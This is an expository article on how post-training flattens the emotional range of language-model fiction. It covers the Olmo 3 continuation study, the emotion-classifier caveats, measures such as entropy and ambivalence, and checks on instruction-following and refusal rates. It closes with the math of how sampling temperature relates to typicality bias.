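# Restoring emotional range in the writing of aligned language models

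## How post-training changes the emotions in a model's writing

Developers build the language model behind a chat assistant in two phases. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, most of it written by people, including web pages, papers, forum arguments and code. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. It can extend half a story, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because exam papers look like that. The second phase, *post-training*, turns the base model into an *aligned model*, an assistant that follows instructions, answers politely and declines some requests.

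Post-training also changes which emotions appear in the model's prose. In fiction, anger, conflict and surprise become rarer and neutral narration becomes more common. Related shifts occur outside fiction. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) found that preference training weakens the sentiment of summaries, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-4o was far more polite than real customers when it played a customer. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured a shift toward subdued emotions inside a Claude model. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found at most a weak version of that shift in Google's Gemma.

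Post-training reduces *emotional range*, which is how widely the emotions expressed in a set of texts are spread, compared with human texts written for the same purpose. Range is a property of the whole set, so one calm paragraph is not evidence of a loss. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short essay on Gwern Branwen's website, describes the same difficulty in detecting *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's answers on a few typical ones when many would be acceptable. Each answer may look better than before, and the loss is visible only across many answers.

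### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient for studying the stages of post-training because the institute released its training data and a saved copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) after each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they made the instruction-following version. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample answers to about 2.15 million prompts in chat, mathematics, coding, safety and other subjects. Other assistants wrote some of those answers, including GPT-4.1, whose replies replaced those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in older data. The team started this stage from a checkpoint already fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, so the step from "base" to "SFT" covers two rounds of imitation.

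The next stage is preference optimization, which for Olmo used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example contains two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's choices to train a separate *reward model* that scores answers, then trains the language model to score well. Olmo's team built its pairs from model outputs instead of people's choices. They either paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and marked the large model's as better, or had a GPT model judge several answers. Any taste in the pairs therefore reached Olmo through other language models.

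The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Olmo's version adds general chat, which another language model scores. None of the stages is designed to change the emotions in fiction.

A finished model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added. Because the choice is random, the same opening can have many continuations. Raising the *temperature* above 1 flattens the probabilities, and lowering it below 1 sharpens them. A second setting, *top-p*, excludes the least likely tokens. At 0.95, the software picks only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

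*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that opens with a painter waking up after an eerie experience in which a room on canvas seemed to spill over into the real world. The base model continued: "Something was terribly wrong. Paul. The painting. There was this paralyzing trepidation." The fully post-trained model continued: "He sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed." The human author had the painter smell bacon frying. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a trend, and the evidence for that trend comes from the counts, not the example.

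### The matched-continuation study

Li and colleagues cut off human short stories partway, had models write the rest, and compared the models' endings with the authors' own. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019; 230 from *Tell Me a Story*, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops from set prompts; and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction without review. They cut each story at four points, after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences.

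The researchers then continued every opening with four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR (the finished assistant). They drew five samples per opening from each checkpoint, at temperature 1.2 and top-p 0.95, which gave about 67,000 continuations per checkpoint. The checkpoints share a pretraining run and an architecture, so differences between them come from post-training or from the way the researchers had to prompt them.

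The team counted emotions with a classifier that scores each sentence on 28 labels, including anger, curiosity, grief, relief and neutral. The labels come from GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments, so the team retrained the classifier on literary sentences. Each sentence counts once, under its highest-scoring label, and the labels are grouped into families. For *The New Yorker*, the percentages of sentences in each family were as follows:

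| Family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise–curiosity (also confusion, realization) | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Threat/anxiety (fear, nervousness) | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness/loss (also grief, disappointment, remorse) | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
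| Warmth/affiliation (joy, love, caring and similar) | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Sampling error is small compared with these differences. The widest 95% interval in the table, for conflict in the base model, runs from 45.6 to 47.8.

The two big losses happen at different stages. SFT accounts for 36 of the 39 points that conflict loses between the base model and the finished assistant. Surprise–curiosity falls more during DPO than during SFT, roughly halving at the DPO stage. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds little to either loss.

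### Anger and surprise go, sadness stays

Researchers often say that aligned models write with a "positivity bias". *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) uses the phrase for simulated chats that score as more positive than human ones. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) uses it for generated stories whose characters mostly get on, more so than in human science fiction. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that model stories cluster at high positive valence (pleasant) and low arousal (calm).

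The *New Yorker* table supports the claim that post-training makes a model's writing calmer, but not the claim that it makes it more pleasant. When the finished assistant continues a *New Yorker* story, warmth is slightly below the human level, and sadness and fear are slightly above it. The three plainly negative families (conflict, threat and sadness) together account for 36.6% of human authors' sentences and 28.9% of the assistant's, but the ratio of warm sentences to negative ones hardly changes. Conflict makes up more than half of the negative sentences in human text and about a quarter of those in the assistant's. "Positivity bias" is therefore too broad a name for this result, because the assistant writes less conflict than human authors but no less sadness or fear.

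The disagreement with the earlier work may come partly from the task. Unlike a model writing from scratch, a model continuing a sad story is given a mood to start from. Li and colleagues warn that their openings anchor tone in this way, and they expect larger effects in free writing.

Post-training can also make a model's language more negative. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models in three families by giving both the same first words of an assistant's reply and measuring the emotion in what followed. In Gemma, post-training amplified expressions of distress, though these replies were in an assistant's own voice and not fiction.

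The count leaves out *mixed emotion*, which is positive and negative feeling expressed together in one passage, as in a fond farewell. Each sentence gets only one label, so a bittersweet line has to count as sadness, love, or perhaps neutral. The table therefore doesn't show whether bittersweet writing survives post-training.

The study also found that post-training made shifts in topic more even and narrowed the range of styles. The size of the jump in meaning from one sentence to the next, relative to the average jump, varied 22% less in the finished assistant's stories than in human ones. In one human story, the narrator floats in the sea wishing the moment would last, and then a bell clangs and it is time for lunch. Given the same opening, the assistant has a shadow slide over the sand and builds suspense steadily from there. The assistant's style varied about half as much across stories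 as the human authors' did, and its five samples for a single opening varied less than half as much in style as the base model's five.

Such general measures are not a reliable substitute for measuring emotion. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) measured how improbable a human author's next sentence was under each model, compared with the model's own. This separate continuation study used *New Yorker* and *Tell Me a Story* fiction, at temperature 1.0 with no top-p cut. Human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising. For Olmo 3 at 32 billion parameters, the ratio on *New Yorker* stories was 2.15 for the base model and 2.99 for the instruction-tuned one, which is consistent with general narrowing. But for Llama-3.1-8B the ratio barely changed, from 2.17 to 2.13, even though Li and colleagues' data show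 a large fall in charged emotion on *New Yorker* stories for the same pair of models. Post-training can apparently remove much of the base model's emotional charge while leaving its word-by-word unpredictability about the same.

### How far from human writing the assistant ends up

In Li and colleagues' table of *New Yorker* figures, post-training brings conflict and surprise–curiosity closer to human text and moves neutral slightly farther away. Conflict goes from 26.7 percentage points too high to 12.3 too low, surprise–curiosity from 11.5 too high to 8.0 too low, and neutral from 15.5 too low to 16.4 too high. Li and colleagues write that the base model starts out with too much emotion and that post-training over-corrects, but their claim that all three categories end farther from human text than they began is true only of neutral.

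Whether the assistant ends up farther from human text than the base model depends on how the gap is measured. The base model has 2.3 times the human share of conflict, and human text has 2.6 times the assistant's share, so in ratios the assistant is slightly farther away on conflict. It is also farther away on surprise–curiosity, but closer on neutral. The paper plots percentage-point gaps, however, and on that scale the claim that the assistant ends up farther away fails for two of its three markers.

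The emotional gap between human writing and the finished assistant's is much smaller in the other two collections, mainly because the human stories differ. Conflict and surprise–curiosity, which the researchers together call *affective charge*, make up 41.0% of human sentences in *New Yorker* fiction, against 26.5% in *Tell Me a Story* and 23.2% on StoryStar. The assistant's shares vary much less, at 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%. Its surplus of neutral narration is therefore 16 points for *The New Yorker*, 4 points for *Tell Me a Story* and almost nothing for StoryStar. The assistant still uses less conflict than human writers in all three collections, with well under half the human share in *New Yorker* continuations and about half in the other two.

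The researchers also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on all three collections. Affective charge fell after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons. The results for *The New Yorker* are below. The human figures differ slightly because each comparison used its own matched subset of stories.

| Model | Human | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
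| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0 | 67.6 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 | 68.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 | 55.1 | 32.8 |

All three tuned models end within about two points of the human authors. On the two less polished collections, every tuned model stays above the human level, and Llama is at more than twice that level. Post-training generally makes fiction less charged than the base model's, but this study finds that it makes fiction flatter than human writing only for Olmo. The comparison also combines conflict with surprise–curiosity, so a tuned model could match the human total and still express less anger than human writing does. All four families are open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the study covers none of the large commercial assistants.

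### Doubts about the measurement

The classifier makes many mistakes. On 1,000 held-out literary sentences, it matched GPT-5.5's choice among 28 labels 53% of the time, and its choice among four broad groups (conflict, surprise–curiosity, neutral, everything else) 66% of the time. It found 79% of the neutral sentences but only 52% of the conflict ones. Three human annotators checked a sample of GPT-5.5's labels and agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sadness row needs particular caution because fewer than half of the sentences the classifier labelled as sad had that label in the reference set, and it found none of the four examples of grief.

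Li and colleagues answer that these errors affect human and model text equally and so can only make a real difference look smaller. In their simulation, noise of this size made a true gap of 20 points look like about 10. They also recomputed the *New Yorker* figures from the classifier's full probabilities instead of its top label, and the gap in affective charge between human and assistant fell only from 20.3 points to 16.9. This is reassuring, but the argument holds only if the error rates are equal on both kinds of text, and the test sentences included none of the models' continuations. If aligned models name feelings that human authors imply, the error rates would differ.

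Differences in prompting are a smaller concern. The base model received only the bare opening, while the other checkpoints were also told to continue the story in the same style and voice, to a stated length. To measure the instruction's effect, the researchers added it before the base model's opening. For *The New Yorker*, affective charge in the base model's continuations fell from 79.0% to 68.9% and neutral rose from 13.3% to 18.8%, about a sixth of the gap between the base model and the finished assistant. The instruction changed little in the other two collections. In the *New Yorker* continuations, it also lowered conflict and raised surprise–curiosity, so the prompt explains some of the steep fall in conflict between base and SFT. All checkpoints from SFT onward received the same instruction.

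The length of the base model's sentences is a more serious problem. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 sentences and 498 words, against 56 sentences and 875 words for the human endings, or about 41 words per sentence against 16. A longer sentence has more room for an angry phrase, and one such phrase can get the whole sentence classified as conflict. Across the three collections, the base model's excess of affective charge over the human level rises with its average sentence length, from 10 points at 23 words to 18 points at 29 words and 38 points at 41 words. Three data points don't prove that sentence length is the cause, and the researchers offer another explanation, that emotionally marked genres are over-represented in web text. Still, the base model's figure of 46.7% for conflict looks inflated. The study used only one temperature setting, so it doesn't show whether the long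 sentences would persist at a lower one.

None of this affects the comparison between human authors and the finished assistant, whose sentences are about equally long (16 and 15 words). When the researchers adjusted for the number of sentences in each continuation, the assistant still had 14 points less conflict than the human authors and 17 points more neutral narration. That is the study's firmest result, and it is much less certain how much emotion the base model's writing had to begin with.

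### Whether post-training is just good editing

Li and colleagues also raise a more favourable reading of these changes. If the base model writes melodrama, post-training may act like a firm editor, cutting overwrought passages, smoothing erratic shifts and holding the writing to one style.

They give two replies. The first is that the assistant overshoots and ends up farther from human affect than the base model was. This reply is weak, because the figures above show that it holds only for neutral narration. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma results weaken it further. On *The New Yorker*, those models went from far too emotionally charged to about as charged as the human authors, which is roughly what one would want from an editor.

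Their second reply is better. Of the collections, the finished Olmo departs most from *The New Yorker*, whose stories are professionally edited and carry twice the emotional charge of the model's continuations. The magazine also selects its stories, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of editing. But a good editor also adapts to each manuscript, while Olmo's assistant brings three very different kinds of fiction to nearly the same emotional level.

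The figures on conflict in the other two collections are even harder to reconcile with the editing view, though the researchers do not make this argument. The base model had little excess conflict to trim, since its share was 12.2% in *Tell Me a Story*, against 11.2% for the human writers, and 9.7% on StoryStar, against 9.9%. Post-training still cut the model's share to 5.9% in *Tell Me a Story* and 5.2% on StoryStar.

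## What it means to restore emotional range

Putting anger back into an assistant's fiction doesn't by itself restore its emotional range. A remedy can change the emotion in a model's writing in five ways, and a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Suppose a user asks for twenty stories about siblings dividing up their dead father's belongings, and all twenty come out calm and faintly sad. A remedy might change any of these:

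- Average valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the stories are overall. It falls if all twenty become bleaker.
- Spread is how the stories divide among different emotions. It grows if some siblings fight, some laugh and some are frightened by what they find.
- Intensity is how strongly a story expresses its emotion. It rises if faint sadness turns into sobbing, even if nobody in the stories feels anything but sad.
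- Fit is whether the emotion suits the request. A furious story fits badly if the user wanted something to read aloud at the funeral.
- Mixture is whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings occur together in one passage, as when the siblings laugh at their father's ties and start to cry.

Only the spread counts as emotional range. The other four matter because researchers can easily measure one of them and mistake it for range.

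A simple way to check valence and spread is to score each text from unpleasant to pleasant and report the average and variance of the scores. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) does this for simulated people seeking emotional support, and finds that existing simulators tend to be too optimistic. But the variance captures only part of the spread, because the scores measure only pleasantness. A model that replaced all its grief with equally unpleasant rage would get the same average and variance as before.

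Intensity is also easy to mistake for range. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition, had GPT-4o reduce each one to a short premise, and had it write a new story from the premise alone. In one human story, a man called Tom sits on a park bench, sips from a hidden bottle, and remembers drunkenly screaming for Bella in a children's playground. In GPT-4o's version, a man clutches his dead daughter's toy lion while the memory twists in him like a knife, and the story ends with a flicker of resolve to change.

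The researchers then asked 101 readers which story in each pair was kitschier. Among readers who understood kitsch as writing that is sentimental or relies on stock emotions, 85% of the ratings picked GPT-4o's story. But 67% of all ratings picked GPT-4o's story as more enjoyable. These stories had plenty of emotion, but of a familiar kind, and readers' enjoyment of them is not evidence of range. The premise given to GPT-4o already mentioned "heartbreaking guilt and despair", so the prompt may explain some of the explicitness.

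The emotion in a text can fail to fit its context even when the overall mix of emotions looks human. The finished assistant that Li and colleagues studied wrote at nearly the same emotional level in all three story collections, although its prompt told it to maintain each story's tone. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared human and model texts for particular emotions. Human texts for anger, fear and sadness scored near zero on a measure of positive tone, and the scores for DeepSeek and GPT-4o were markedly different. The study also found that models often seemed emotionally coherent only because they exaggerated emotional cues, so a text can overdo the signals of an emotion and still get its tone wrong.

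### Measuring spread against human writing

Shannon entropy measures spread. If pᵢ is the share of sentences in emotion family i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result, H, is in bits. It is 0 if every sentence falls in one family, and with seven families it reaches its maximum of 2.81 when all seven are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the *effective number* of families, which is how many equally common families would have the same entropy. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) uses an effective number to compare how people and models rate social emotions on a six-point scale, and finds that people generally use the scale more evenly than models.

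Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If pᵢ is a family's share in the model's text and qᵢ is its share in human text, then

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In percentage points, this measure is the number of sentences in every hundred that would have to change family for the two distributions to match. The sum is halved because each moved sentence would otherwise count twice, once in the family it leaves and once in the family it joins. For the finished assistant, the seven gaps from human text in Li and colleagues' *New Yorker* table are 12.3, 8.0, 2.3, 2.3, 0.8, 16.4 and 0.2 points. They add up to 42.3, and half of that is about 21.

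The two formulas give these results for the whole table. The last row is an imaginary text with equal shares of all seven families.

| Text | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of families | Distance from human text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.58 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Base | 1.86 | 3.6 | 38 |
| SFT | 2.45 | 5.5 | 12 |
| DPO | 2.43 | 5.4 | 20 |
| RLVR (finished assistant) | 2.39 | 5.2 | 21 |
| Equal shares | 2.81 | 7.0 | 27 |

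The base model does worst of the four checkpoints on both measures. Almost 80% of its sentences express conflict or surprise–curiosity, so few express sadness, fear or warmth. Even if its long sentences inflate that figure, a remedy should try to match human writing rather than the base model's.

A wider emotional spread doesn't always bring the assistant's writing closer to human writing. Human authors don't use all seven families equally, and more than a quarter of their sentences are neutral. Pushing the assistant toward equal shares would raise its entropy above the human level and leave it about 6 points farther from human writing than it is now.

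Entropy also doesn't depend on which emotion has which share. Swapping the shares of conflict and warmth in human text would leave entropy at 2.58 bits but move the distribution about 14 points from the original. Similarly, from SFT to DPO, entropy falls by only 0.02 bits while the distance from human text rises from 12 points to 20.

The distance also has a weakness, because it adds together different kinds of error. SFT comes closest to human text, but mainly because it has less neutral narration than the later stages. Its share of conflict is still only about half the human share. Rolling the assistant back to that stage would cut the distance by about 40% but restore very little of the missing anger. Showing that a remedy restores a particular emotion therefore requires the figure for that emotion as well as the total distance.

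Effective numbers can also mislead when some responses list several answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and labelled what each response compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, even though 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Most of the rarer comparisons came from responses that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. An assistant asked for a story could similarly raise its emotional entropy by offering a list of moods, without writing any single story differently.

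### Mixed emotion in one passage

Neither formula can detect mixed emotion when each sentence has only one label. An alternative is to give each passage two scores, P for the strength of its positive feeling and N for the strength of its negative feeling. Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, took this approach in a system that detects ambivalence in videos of people answering questions. Among its inputs is an index from earlier work in psychology:

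ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average strength of the two feelings, and the second subtracts the imbalance between them. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 4, three kinds of passage come out like this:

| Passage | P | N | Net sentiment (P − N) | Ambivalence index | Smaller of P and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fond, painful farewell | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A happy wedding toast | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
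| A nearly flat description | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Net sentiment is 0 for both the farewell and the flat description, so it can't distinguish strong mixed feeling from hardly any feeling. Martins and colleagues attribute this observation to Kaplan, who called it the ambivalence–indifference problem. It matters for aligned models because post-training adds neutral prose. A remedy could turn every flat passage into a bittersweet one without changing the average net sentiment.

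The index gives a passage with no feeling at all (P = 0, N = 0) a score of 0, which is higher than the wedding toast's −2. Replacing joyful passages with emotionless ones would therefore raise the average index, so flattening could look like a gain in mixed emotion. Using the smaller of P and N instead, a measure that Martins and colleagues also credit to Kaplan, avoids this problem because both the toast and the emotionless passage score 0. Counting the passages whose index exceeds a fixed level, such as 2, would also work.

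The length of the passage being scored also affects the result. Martins and colleagues cut each answer of about 130 words into overlapping windows of about 24 words, but calculated ambivalence over the whole answer. They did this because opposing feelings may fall in different windows and a short window may contain too little emotional language to score. But a story with a happy first half and a grim second half would count as mixed if scored as a whole, even if no passage in it were bittersweet.

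### When the totals match but the stories don't

Suppose one model writes a hundred stories, fifty joyful throughout and fifty grim throughout. Another model writes a hundred bittersweet stories, each with half its sentences joyful and half grim. If the stories are equally long, both sets contain 50% joyful and 50% grim sentences. Both sets then have an entropy of 1 bit and the distance between them is zero, even though only the second contains any bittersweet stories.

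Schaeffer and colleagues explain the same problem using two forests with the same 50 tree species. In one, every small plot has all 50 species. In the other, each plot has only one species, which differs from plot to plot. Counting the species in each whole forest gives 50 for both, so the forests can only be told apart by comparing plots.

Entropy allows the same kind of comparison. For stories of equal length, the entropy of the pooled sentences equals the average entropy within each story plus an amount due to differences between stories. The set of joyful and grim stories has 0 bits within stories and 1 bit between them, while the bittersweet set has 1 bit within and 0 between. A story that turns from joy to grief halfway through also has 1 bit within it, so a high figure within stories doesn't prove that emotions are mixed, and mixture has to be scored passage by passage.

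*The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) makes a similar separation for human fiction by comparing characters' emotional arcs within and across novels. It finds that characters rarely follow uniform arcs. Li and colleagues' seven-family shares, by contrast, average over all the stories, so we can't tell from them whether the finished assistant's 7.7% share of conflict is spread thinly over every story or concentrated in a few. A remedy for the first problem might not fix the second.

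### Varied plots and varied wording

Studies of diversity in model writing often measure plot or wording rather than emotion. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) had GPT-5 break short stories down into abstract themes, actions and outcomes. They then used these components to compare each story with two others and determine which was closer. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, it was the closer one 80 to 90% of the time for most of the larger models, compared with 30.8% for human stories.

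That is strong evidence that the models repeat their plots, but it doesn't show whether they repeat their emotions. Stories that all begin "Without a goodbye" could be about a breakup, a death and an emigration and still all be wistful. The same plot about a ruined wedding could also be told as a farce or a tragedy. A remedy that improves a plot measure therefore may or may not have widened the emotional range.

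Varied wording is an even weaker guide to emotional range. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that model texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, scoring 43.0 against 38.5 on a measure of how seldom words repeat. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), every model but one had higher word entropy than human journalists, but every model used a narrower range of grammatical constructions. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human and 800 model essays on the same topics and found them about equally varied in meaning, but the human essays were much more varied in style. None of the three studies measured emotion. Since the same texts can be varied in one of these respects and not in another, there is little reason to assume that emotional variety follows any of them.

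### What emotion labels miss

Measuring emotion directly raises a different problem, because labels tend to miss understated feeling. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on recognizing apparent and hidden emotions. All nine did worse on hidden emotions in both English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5's accuracy was 60% for apparent emotions and 32% for hidden ones, and no model scored above 39% on hidden ones.

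In one test item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled this as grievance, but the correct label was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues found that different models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt in both languages. A judge model that makes this mistake would undercount conflict in restrained prose and might count some of it as sadness. The classifier behind Li and colleagues' table learned its labels from GPT-5.5, which Lv and colleagues did not test, so it is unclear whether the table has this problem.

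Labels also lose detail. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. They hid the emotion words and had 14 language models fill them in. The models seldom chose the exact word, though some captured the broad emotion. The researchers argue that most emotion datasets rely on outsiders' guesses, short lists of labels and very short texts. The comments in GoEmotions, which supplied the 28 labels for Li and colleagues' classifier, average 13 words.

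Short texts are especially hard to label when the writer implies a feeling without naming it. In the human story, Tom waits until the joggers are out of sight before he takes a sip from his bottle. This is desolate to a reader who knows about the playground, but a classifier given only that sentence could reasonably label it neutral. The feeling in GPT-4o's line about the twisting knife is much harder to miss. Labeling single sentences could therefore make the human story look flatter than it is, and could favor a remedy that only got the model to name its characters' feelings. To guard against this, people would need to read a sample of whole passages without knowing which ones the remedy had produced.

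### Keeping instructions and refusals intact

A model could match the human distribution of emotions and still be useless, for example if it wrote angry stories for users who wanted gentle ones. A remedy must also meet two other conditions.

A model with its emotional range restored should still do what the user asked. A basic test is to give the model the same requests with and without the remedy and check details that are easy to verify, such as length, setting, characters and point of view. In Li and colleagues' study, the prompt set the length of the human endings as the target, and the finished assistant's *New Yorker* continuations averaged 90% of it. A remedy shouldn't move that average further from the target.

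The test should also cover requests for a particular emotion, including calm. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a text's tone matches a target emotion. The judge is instructed to ignore whether the events themselves are good or bad, which is sensible because someone may legitimately ask for a cheerful account of a disaster. But a judge that is given the target may be biased toward finding it. A stricter version would hide the target and have the judge name the emotion. Comparing the requested and named emotions would then expose a remedy that had simply added anger everywhere, because the judge would name anger in stories that were supposed to be tender.

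The other condition is that the model still refuses what it should, without refusing harmless dark material. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures this with an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and a harmful-compliance rate, the share of toxic prompts that it answers with unsafe content. Both rates are needed, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful-compliance rate of zero.

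XSTest, a standard set of test prompts, has 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones and 200 that are unsafe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) runs it with a classifier that judges refusal and harm separately, because a response that doesn't refuse doesn't necessarily comply. This separation is important for any remedy that makes an assistant more like its base model, since a base model may respond to a dangerous question with more questions, which neither refuses nor helps.

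Even separate labels can miss an answer that only partly complies. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) prints a model's answer to a question about how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The judge labeled it a normal answer rather than a refusal, but it begins by warning that the question needs a careful response, and one of its suggestions is to sacrifice one of the player's own cities. The equivalent in fiction would be a murderer's monologue with a disclaimer, or a murderer who repents in the last line. To catch such cases, a test needs dark but harmless writing requests, requests that use a story to obtain real harmful instructions, and a reader who checks whether the finished story is as dark as the user wanted.

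## Raising the sampling temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest of the five remedies to apply. It requires no training or prompt changes, only a different number in the software that picks each token. Whether it can restore anger or bittersweetness depends on how post-training removed them. If training only made the model's most likely answers even more likely, a higher temperature can in theory reverse the change. If training specifically made angry text less likely, a higher temperature recovers only part of the anger, and raising it further distorts the rest of the distribution.

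### How temperature, top-p and min-p work

Before each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 2 therefore takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, and a temperature of 0.5 squares it.

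Suppose the text so far is "She put down the phone and", and the model gives "sighed" 60%, "smiled" 30% and "screamed" 10%. At temperature 2 these become 47%, 33% and 19%, and at temperature 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%. The words keep the same order of likelihood at every temperature. Near temperature 0 the software always picks "sighed", and at a very high temperature all tokens become about equally likely.

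Tens of thousands of tokens make no sense after "She put down the phone and". Each has a tiny probability, but together their probability grows quickly as the temperature rises. Developers therefore combine temperature with a rule that excludes the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, whereas top-p keeps as many of them as it takes to reach a total probability of p. Min-p keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as likely as the top one. With min-p at 0.1, the cutoff in the example is a tenth of the top token's 60%, or 6%, so "screamed" is kept. If the top token had only 5%, the cutoff would drop to 0.5% and many more tokens would be kept.

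### How a taste for typical text sharpens a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain why a higher temperature might undo some of the narrowing. They start from psychological findings that people like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. When two answers are equally good, raters should then tend to choose the more conventional one. The researchers call this *typicality bias* and write the reward that preference training learns as

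r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. The first term is how well the answer does its job. The second measures how typical the answer is, using π_ref(y | x), the probability that the base model gives it. The strength of the bias is α. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt.

RLHF looks for the model π that earns the highest average reward after paying a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

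maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the size of the charge. This problem has a known exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each answer's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over all possible answers. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e (about 2.7).

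The next step is to put the biased reward into this solution. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term is equal for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling. Collecting the powers of π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among answers that do the job equally well, as many stories do, the last factor is the same and cancels, leaving π_ref raised to the power γ. This is the temperature formula with T = 1/γ. Preference training has in effect lowered the temperature, and sampling at T = γ would raise it back.

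To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

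These estimates show the direction of the bias much better than its strength, so they can't be used to determine the right temperature. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. For answers 200 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, a common setting, γ would then be about 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7.

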